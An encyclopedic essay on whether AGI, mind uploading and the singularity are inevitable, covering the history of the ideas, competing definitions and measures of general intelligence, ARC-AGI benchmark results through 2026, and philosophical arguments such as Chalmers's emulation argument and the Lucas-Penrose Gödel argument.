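# Are artificial general intelligence, mind uploading and the singularity inevitable?

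## What general AI, mind uploading and the singularity mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), mind uploading and the technological singularity are three predictions about what computers will eventually do. AGI would be a machine that matches people across the whole range of cognitive tasks. Mind uploading would transfer a person's mind to a computer. The singularity would be a break in human history that occurred if AI systems built better AI systems and far surpassed human intelligence. The three predictions come from different people and draw on different sciences, and one could come true while the others fail. Futurists still often describe them as stages of one future, and some call that future inevitable.

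### The basic terms

For most of the field's history, AI systems have been narrow, meaning that engineers built or trained each one for a single task or a small family of tasks. A chess program, for example, cannot drive a car. AGI would not be limited in this way, but writers define it differently. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of how people argue about the future of AI, applies the term to anything that matches or surpasses human intelligence "across a range of different tasks". Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* reserves it for a machine that performs any cognitive task at least as well as any human. A system could meet the first definition years before the second, so two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may just be using different definitions.

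Superintelligence means intelligence far above the human level in nearly every domain. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives a rough scale. It starts with AI at least as intelligent as an average human, moves up to AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and ends with superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The scale makes sense only if intelligence is a single quantity that can be compared across very different systems. Chalmers assumes this at the start of his argument and acknowledges that someone might reject the assumption.

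Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. If this process quickly produced superintelligence, the result would be an intelligence explosion. The singularity is the effect that this explosion in machine intelligence would have on human history.

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour and mental functions. Mind uploading adds the claim that the person has moved into the model. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, lists destructive uploading, in which technicians slice the brain and scan it layer by layer; gradual uploading, in which tiny devices replace the brain piece by piece; and reconstructive uploading, a kind of virtual resurrection. With any of these methods, the emulation could work perfectly and people could still disagree about whether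 the original person had survived.

### Where the ideas came from

The word "singularity" and the mechanism behind it have separate histories. The word entered the subject through *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", a point past which human affairs could not go on as before. His sentence does not mention intelligent machines. Later writers usually credit the phrase to von Neumann, but Ulam, a friend of his for 25 years, reported the conversation without putting the words in quotation marks.

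Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (reprinted in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The statistician I. J. Good described how this could happen. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could set a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. Good (1962) supposed that engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a little more money, one with that of a baby Newton. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one.

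*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the famous version of the intelligence explosion argument. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first such machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make".

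Chalmers and many others end the quotation there, but in the same sentence Good added a condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building the machine early, and he thought it more probable than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century. He expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", a prediction that has held up better than his date.

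Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, joined the word to the mechanism. He first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and put the idea into print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, according to quotations collected in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. There he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, a transition that nobody on this side of it could see into. A decade later he expanded the idea for a NASA symposium. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and he named four ways it might come about:

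- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large networks that wake up together with their users;
- interfaces so intimate that the person using one counts as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

Vinge knew of Ulam's obituary of von Neumann and thought von Neumann had meant ordinary progress that had become very fast. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he wrote, people would merely get "a glut of technical riches".

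The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass audience. In *The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast and deep that human life is "irreversibly transformed". The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed* reported in 2005 that he expected it around 2045. He also expected people to merge with their machines and perhaps leave their bodies.

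Academic philosophers mostly ignored the singularity until Chalmers's 2010 paper. Chalmers suspected that the subject's speculative flavour had put them off, so he set out the argument in numbered premises; anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* then published two special issues of replies. Awret, who edited them, counted more than 20 commentaries by philosophers, AI researchers, science-fiction writers and others, and called Chalmers the first to analyse the idea philosophically in detail.

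### Three senses of "singularity"

By 2007, the word "singularity" had come to mean several things. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI, sorted its users into three schools, including his own, and described a modest "core claim" and a much bolder "strong claim" for each.

The core claim of the accelerating change school, which includes Kurzweil, is that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a technology such as AI will arrive. Fisher and Severini trace this thinking to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction and later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

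The event horizon school, which Yudkowsky associates with Vinge, is named after the boundary of a black hole. Its core claim is that minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind from anything in the past. Its strong claim adds that nobody can predict such a future at all, because a person would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman intelligence to know what it would do. Yudkowsky compares this to predicting the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. A person who could always tell where it would move would play chess as well as it does.

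The intelligence explosion school began with Good, and Yudkowsky considers himself a member. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until the process reaches physical limits.

Yudkowsky's main point is that the core claims support one another while the strong claims conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to predict what computers will be like in 2099. If superhuman AI arrives before then, that forecast contradicts both the strong event horizon claim, that nobody can predict anything past that point, and the strong explosion claim, that progress would speed up and no longer follow Moore's law.

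In a stricter, mathematical sense, a singularity is a point at which a quantity goes to infinity. Chalmers illustrates this with an early calculation of Yudkowsky's. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and that AI systems as capable as people take over the work. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would fit into that time. Such growth is called singular, unlike exponential growth, in which a quantity doubles at a fixed interval and is finite at every date. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out the infinite version, and he uses "singularity" for Good's intelligence explosion whether or not anything becomes infinite.

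### How the predictions come apart

Kurzweil's *Reinventing humanity* predicts that the merger of people with machines will accompany a sudden explosion in machine intelligence. Nothing in the definitions requires the predictions to come true together, and it is easy to describe worlds in which only some of them do.

AGI could arrive without an intelligence explosion. Suppose a company builds a system that does every kind of mental work, including AI research, as well as a competent professional. That system would be AGI, and it would probably cause an upheaval in labour markets. But if gains in intelligence bring diminishing returns in the ability to design machines, a possibility Awret finds in the commentary by the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, each new generation of the system would be a smaller improvement on the last.

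If programming and machine learning both stalled well short of human ability while brain scanning kept improving, neuroscientists might still copy a human brain into a computer cell by cell and run the copy, without ever working out how it thinks. A working emulation would itself be a kind of AGI, because it could do whatever the original brain could do. AGI might also arrive by other means, without anyone having emulated even a mouse's brain.

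An intelligence explosion without uploading is the easiest case to picture, since it is what Good described in 1965. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a more recent version, with three feedback loops that might drive the process, none of which involves scanning a brain. AI systems might improve AI software, chip design, or the factories that make the chips. Better software alone might be enough, or the explosion might need two of the loops or all three.

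An intelligence explosion could even happen without AGI. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence through better interfaces and networks might be a much easier way to create superhuman minds than building them from scratch, and Yudkowsky imagines people with brain implants designing the next generation of implants.

AGI, an intelligence explosion and mind uploading can be no more likely together than the least likely of the three. For example, if a forecaster gives AGI by 2045 a probability of 80 per cent, an intelligence explosion by then 40 per cent, and uploading by then 5 per cent, the chance of all three by 2045 is at most 5 per cent, however strong the evidence for AGI becomes. These figures are invented.

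### Possible, likely, near and inevitable

People who argue about these predictions also confuse four different claims. Calling AGI possible means only that neither logic nor the laws of nature rule it out. The relevant evidence concerns whether the brain is a physical mechanism, whether a machine could do what that mechanism does, and whether some theorem or physical limit would prevent it. Failed attempts to build AGI would leave the question open, however many there were, until one succeeded. For an intelligence explosion, the relevant limits are on how far intelligence can rise above the human level. The possibility of uploading is harder to settle because the question is partly philosophical, and no measurement of an emulation could show by itself that the person had survived.

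Knowing that a development is possible tells us little about how likely it is, because many possible machines never get built. The useful evidence about likelihood concerns cost, effort and incentives, the number of separate things that must go right, and how similar forecasts have turned out.

Nearness is a question of dates, and the relevant evidence includes measured rates of progress and the problems that remain unsolved. In 2010 Chalmers thought human-level AI was likely but not near. He put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half, but wrote that he would be surprised to see it within three decades. In his argument, "before long" means within centuries. Missed dates are mainly evidence about nearness. Good's ultraintelligent machine did not arrive by 2000, and the singularity that Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 for 2021, a prediction he later disowned, did not arrive either.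 Both misses are evidence against the methods that produced the dates, but almost no evidence that the machines are impossible.

Inevitability is the strongest of the four claims, since it means that no realistic course of events avoids the outcome. A rising trend cannot establish this, because it only shows what happened while people kept working on the technology. One would also need evidence about whether a war, a ban or a loss of interest could stop the work, and for how long. Chalmers calls such things defeaters and qualifies every step of his argument with "absent defeaters", so his conclusion is conditional. Vinge made a bolder claim in 1993: "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will." His reason was that rivals would compete to get there first. Fisher and Severini call this position strong transformationalism. They contrast it with a weak form, which they find in the philosopher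 Nick Bostrom and which holds that the transformation is probable but cannot be guaranteed in advance.

Vinge later sounded more like the weak camp. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) still rated the singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome" for the near future, but he spent the rest of the talk on futures in which it never comes. In one of them, the "Age of Failed Dreams", nobody ever works out how to write the software.

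## General intelligence as a target separate from narrow AI

Whether anyone can write the software missing from Vinge's "Age of Failed Dreams" depends partly on what that software would have to do. The argument for treating general intelligence as a separate goal is that a narrow system's skill usually doesn't extend beyond the task its engineers had in mind. Computers have beaten people at one task after another for decades, but those successes may not be steps towards AGI.

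### Why narrow successes do not add up

Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter imagine a change to the rules of chess. Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. Kasparov could also learn an unrelated game in an afternoon, while Deep Blue could not learn one at all.

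In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet treats skill as the output of intelligence, not as intelligence itself. A developer can make a system highly skilled at almost any task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or practice, but we can infer little from that skill about how the system would cope with something new.

If a company bundled a thousand narrow systems into one product, a person or machine would still have to recognise which system suited a new problem and work out what to do when none did. People doing this would be supplying the general intelligence themselves, while a machine that did it would already have general intelligence and be using the narrow systems as tools.

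Narrow systems can still be important. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Definition of AGI* that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. They mention this because OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, a test that a narrow product could pass.

### Four definitions and their scoring rules

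Legg and Hutter compared dozens of definitions of intelligence, mostly by psychologists, and boiled them down to one sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment here is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game or a puzzle. They then turned the sentence into a formula for the universal intelligence Υ of an agent π:

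Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits about one millionth.

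The environments must be weighted because there are infinitely many of them and they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but the correct answer on an intelligence test would be 10. The weighting gives higher scores to agents that, on average, favour simple explanations.

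Deep Blue scores badly on this measure. It gets a very high reward at chess, but chess takes many bits to describe and so has a tiny weight, and Deep Blue gets little reward in other environments. Legg and Hutter show that a crude program that only remembers which actions have led to reward would score higher, because almost every environment has some regularity it could exploit.

The weighting is also the most disputed part of the formula. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. In practice, nobody can calculate an agent's true score, because no program can compute K exactly. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge that building a usable test from the definition is not straightforward.

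Chollet's definition measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form:

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalising is harder the more the test differs from the practice. If two systems reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 hands and the other after a million, the first is far more intelligent on Chollet's definition, unless its designers had built in a knowledge of card games. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, but accepts that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence.

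Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid in 2023 that separates how well a system performs from how general it is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise its levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). A "Competent" general system performs as well as the median skilled adult on most tasks. An "Expert" system must reach the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system must outperform everyone. In the version of the grid in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), the general column covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, counts as a narrow Virtuoso. AI systems around 2024 reached only the lowest general level, "Emerging AGI".

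Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They used a standard psychological theory of human abilities to choose ten domains, worth 10 points each, and adapted tests that psychologists give to people. An AI that scored 100 per cent would count as AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
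| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models scored zero on storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia, since a model that cannot keep learning has to be given the same background again in every conversation. They also warn against relying on the total score, because a system could score 90 per cent overall and still be badly impaired by a zero in that domain.

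The same system can rate very differently under different definitions. Suppose a system earns full marks in eight of the ten domains but nothing for on-the-spot reasoning or for storing new memories. It would score 80 per cent on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, well above GPT-5. If it also needed a million hands to learn a card game that a person picks up in 20, it would be barely intelligent on Chollet's definition, however much it knew. A system that knew little but learned everything as quickly as a person would score low on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale but count as intelligent on Chollet's definition.

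Legg and Hutter saw the same disagreement in the question of whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, and thought it was about how soon an agent has to perform well. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems easily meet them, while those based on acquiring skills may end up measuring aptitude for one type of puzzle.

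### The ARC-AGI tests

Most of these puzzles are Chollet's. He published the first set in 2019 with his definition, and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs the series, called ARC-AGI. In an original task, the solver sees a few pairs of small grids of coloured squares, each pair showing a grid before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule, for example that every closed loop gets filled in, and apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, so memorising old answers should not help much.

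People find most of these tasks easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and together they solved all of them. For ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025, at least two untrained members of the public solved each task that the organisers kept, out of between two and ten people who tried it. The human score of 100 per cent is therefore a group result, and one person taking the whole test could score well below it.

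AI systems took years to score well on ARC-AGI-1 and much less time on its successor, ARC-AGI-2. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks. The Decoder reported that by July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The winning score in the yearly ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

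ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games. Players get no instructions, so they have to explore, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve every game. The benchmark also counts how many actions a player needs, because a player who needs fewer has learned from less experience. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, which leaves out anyone who gave up.

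The best model at the launch scored 0.50 per cent. In *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, ddxgz noted at the time that the next releases did no better, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18 per cent. Within six months the results were very different. The table gives ARC Prize's scores under two harnesses, which are the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember between moves. The December figures come from Faisal.

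| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

GPT-6 Astra received both of its scores on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, explains what changed between them. Under the Standard harness, a model carries forward only what it writes in visible notes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. With the adapter, Astra could therefore build on its earlier work instead of reconstructing it.

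Memory seems to account for most of the gap. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent at every reasoning-effort setting, including "none". Under the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent. On games it solved under both harnesses, the adapter runs were also about 3.66 times faster.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, but those scores came from different harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the fair comparison is 62.7 per cent against 7.8, still an enormous jump. OpenAI had complained in July that the official setup understated its models' abilities. The two settings in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) are retained reasoning and the condensing of long conversations.

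Chollet largely accepted the point. He told The Decoder that general-purpose settings open to every customer are fair, but that harnesses made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, are not. The distinction matters because a good harness can greatly raise a model's score. Strands Agents, which develops one, claims 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16 per cent on the official leaderboard. A person who forgot everything between moves except a page of notes would presumably struggle with these games too, so the adapter score is not a cheat. ARC Prize still thinks that a future AGI should be able to cope with the Standard harness.

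Astra's efficiency is harder for sceptics to explain away. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

However, the benchmark counts only the actions a model takes inside a game. Chollet's formula also divides by prior knowledge and earlier experience, and a language model has trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Astra could therefore beat people at ARC-AGI-3 and still be less intelligent by Chollet's definition. The foundation tries to limit this problem by using games that require only very basic knowledge, but it cannot undo the training a model has already had.

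There is also evidence that a narrow system can do fairly well on these puzzles. Faisal reports that a model trained from scratch with only 76 million parameters, far fewer than modern language models have, scored 35.69 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI either. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The foundation is now working on ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether machines can invent new ideas, and hopes to launch it in early 2027. ARC Prize had warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so adding a new test is consistent with its earlier position. Each test in the series uses tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, so it stops being informative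 once machines can pass it.

### Whether general intelligence is a coherent idea

Some critics think the problem is the concept of general intelligence, not the tests. A single score assumes that intelligence is one quantity, as does Chalmers's scale from the average human to superintelligence. Psychologists have argued about this for a century. Legg and Hutter describe theories that divide human intelligence into seven abilities, or into 120. Charles Spearman, however, observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. He called this shared factor *g*, for general intelligence. A popular compromise puts *g* at the top of a hierarchy, with more specialised abilities below it.

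A single number is harder to defend for machines, because their abilities are so uneven. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a person. Its total depends heavily on the weights. It scores 57 per cent when its ten domains are weighted equally. It would score about 68 per cent if knowledge, literacy and mathematics together made up half the total, and zero if the total were simply the score in its weakest domain. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weightings would be reasonable and recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

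The objection is weaker for AGI itself, because a system that matched people in every domain would match them under any weighting. Only scores below that level depend on the arbitrary choice of weights. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite research finding that many AI abilities correlate strongly with the amount of computation used in training, so these abilities do not improve entirely independently.

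Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, objects that human intelligence is itself specialised, so "general" would be the wrong word for an AI that matches it. Ten on-off switches, for example, have 1,024 possible settings, so there are 2^1,024 different rules for which settings turn on a lamp. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a person could learn only the tiny fraction of those rules that have some simple pattern. Legg and Hutter similarly call the brain "quite specialised" for handling information from the human senses, and wonder whether some learning algorithms might score higher than a human on universal intelligence.

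Chollet can accept all of this, because he thinks that intelligence always relates to some scope of tasks and that the right scope for general AI is the human one. On this view, AGI does not mean the ability to solve every conceivable problem. LeCun's objection is then a good reason to be careful with the name, but it does not show that matching the human range is an incoherent goal. The human range is also the one that matters for most practical purposes, because it covers the work people do.

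In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that AGI is a bad goal for the field even if the concept makes sense, and they describe six traps it leads researchers into. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people believe they are working towards the same thing when they are not. Another is that the promise of a system that can do everything lets its developers put off deciding what it should be for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would rather researchers pursued several specific goals and justified each one.

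*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on Google DeepMind's levels, is partly a reply to the charge of vagueness. It agrees that existing tests miss much of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people, and it proposes a list of the abilities an AGI would need so that researchers can measure each one. This would make the target clearer but would not settle whether anyone should aim for it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could also fairly reply that the word "AGI" adds little once the abilities are listed separately.

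### Language models and the line between narrow and general

The line between narrow and general AI was obvious when AI meant chess programs. Large language models have made it much less obvious. A single model can translate a letter, debug a program and play an unfamiliar game, so it is clearly not narrow, but it may also fail at things most adults can do.

One response is to treat generality as a matter of degree. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise Morris and colleagues for grading performance finely but generality only as narrow or general. They propose five levels of generality instead, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that these depend on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied the tasks are. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion from Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills.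 On this definition, a more intelligent system can learn a wider range of skills, so generality rises with intelligence.

In breadth, the difference between narrow AI and general intelligence seems to be one of degree. Memory is a better candidate for a difference in kind, since GPT-5 scored zero on storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers cover up this gap by giving models very long conversations to work from, which becomes expensive and fails when a job takes days or weeks. The Provider Adapter is a similar workaround. It lets Astra remember a game while playing it, which is not the same as learning a trade over a year. If such workarounds keep improving, though, they could eventually do everything people use long-term memory for, and this difference would also be one of degree.

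If generality comes in degrees, nobody can say whether or when AGI arrived without choosing a threshold. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman suggested at Astra's launch that people might one day look back on the model as the first AGI. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

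## Whether a machine could have general intelligence in principle

By saying "yet", Knoop assumes that some machine could one day be an AGI. Several philosophers and scientists deny this, and their arguments would apply to every future system as much as to Astra. The case that a machine could be an AGI rests mainly on the fact that the human brain is a physical object and is generally intelligent. In 2010, Chalmers built two arguments on that fact, one about how the brain works and the other about how it came to exist.

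### The emulation argument

Chalmers argues roughly as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

A "machine" here is a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every other organ of the body seems to fit this description, and biology gives little reason to make an exception for the brain. An emulation only has to reproduce the approximate patterns of the brain's behaviour, so it doesn't have to predict what a particular person will say on a given day.

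Premise 3 is close to true by definition, because Chalmers measures intelligence only by behaviour. This sets aside objections such as John Searle's Chinese room, which are about whether a system that behaves intelligently understands anything. An emulation that could run a company would change the world even if it didn't understand what it was doing.

The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 2, that people will be able to emulate the brain. Chalmers's main reason for this premise is that the brain is made of microscopic physical processes, and a computer can simulate such processes as closely as anyone likes. The premise also includes a rough date, "before long", which matters less here because someone who expected brain emulation to take ten thousand years could still agree that AGI is possible.

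A dualist might reject premise 1 instead. If a nonphysical mind steered the brain, and no machine could copy what that mind did, then human-level AI might be impossible. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for this strong form of it, though he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

### The evolution argument

Chalmers's other argument is shorter:

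1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, people can produce it before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

Evolution produced general intelligence without foresight, so it seems that designers who can plan ahead should be able to do it much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, since birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

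In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out that inferring we can create intelligence because evolution did assumes that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve. They imagine a universe in which it arises on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Anyone able to ask how hard intelligence is to evolve would still live on one of those few planets. Similarly, a reporter who interviewed only lottery winners could learn nothing about the odds of winning from the fact that they had all won.

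How serious the problem is depends on how we should reason from our own existence, which is unsettled. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Some philosophers think that anyone created this way should consider tails 100 times as likely as heads, because it would put 100 times as many people in their position. Under this rule, called the Self-Indication Assumption, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily. But many people will reject the rule because it also implies that anyone who thinks there is even the slightest chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us must be certain that it does.

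Without that rule, Shulman and Bostrom turn to evidence that observation selection could not guarantee. Our existence meant that we would find intelligence among our own ancestors, but not necessarily among octopuses. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses went on to evolve memory and tool use. Crows evolved these abilities separately, and one crow, Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to retrieve food. The evolution of fairly clever animals from very simple nervous systems therefore seems not to have required an extremely unlikely event.

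If intelligence required a long series of very unlikely steps, the few planets that completed them would usually do so near the end of their habitable periods. Earth probably had about a billion habitable years left when humans evolved. Under a simple model with seven such steps, only 21 per cent of the successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did. Earth's timing therefore makes hundreds of hard steps very unlikely, and suggests that at most one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

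This evidence has gaps. Octopuses, crows and humans all inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and nervous systems may have evolved only once, so an extremely unlikely step toward intelligence could have come before their lineages split. Engineers also can't simply rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating the relevant nervous systems within a year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, and the fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10^16. Engineers would have to find enormous shortcuts, and evolution's success does not show that they will.

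Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolution argument without destroying it. In his reply to critics, Chalmers agreed that such doubts were serious enough to make the argument secondary to the one from emulation. But these doubts are about how hard it is to produce intelligence. Even if only one planet in 10^1000 produced brains, their existence would still show that matter can be arranged to think.

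### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used a theorem of mathematical logic to argue that no machine could be an adequate model of a mind. The steps are:

1. Every machine is a physical version of a formal system, meaning a fixed set of starting statements and rules for deriving new ones.
2. For any consistent formal system that can do simple arithmetic, Kurt Gödel showed how to construct a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is unprovable in the system".
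3. If the system could prove the sentence, the sentence would be false, and a consistent system of this kind cannot prove it. So the sentence is unprovable and therefore true.
4. A person can follow this reasoning and see that the sentence is true, but the machine cannot prove it.
5. Therefore, no machine can do everything a human mind can do.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in the 1990s. According to the summary in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), he started from mathematicians' belief that they understand what they are doing, so the procedures they use ought to be knowable. If those procedures amounted to an algorithm, mathematicians could in principle learn it and construct the sentence that it could not prove. Penrose also answered the objection that mathematicians blindly follow rules too complicated to understand,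 using more intricate reasoning.

The trouble is in step 4. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that the sentence is true *if the system is consistent*, meaning that it never contradicts itself, and a machine can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that the sentence is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent. This may be easy to believe of elementary arithmetic, but nobody could check it for a program as complicated as a human mind.

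Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If our minds were machines, we would therefore be unable to prove our own consistency, and we do seem unable to. People often contradict themselves, and experts have trusted mathematical systems that later turned out to be inconsistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* says that Lucas's argument runs into trouble if human minds turn out to be inconsistent, and also if nobody can show that they are consistent.

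Even if the argument worked, it would not rule out AGI, because engineers might still build something that worked as the brain does, even if it was not a computer in the ordinary sense. Penrose thinks that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, and Chalmers replies that an artificial system could exploit the same processes. Lucas himself allowed that people might one day build something out of silicon that had a mind of its own.

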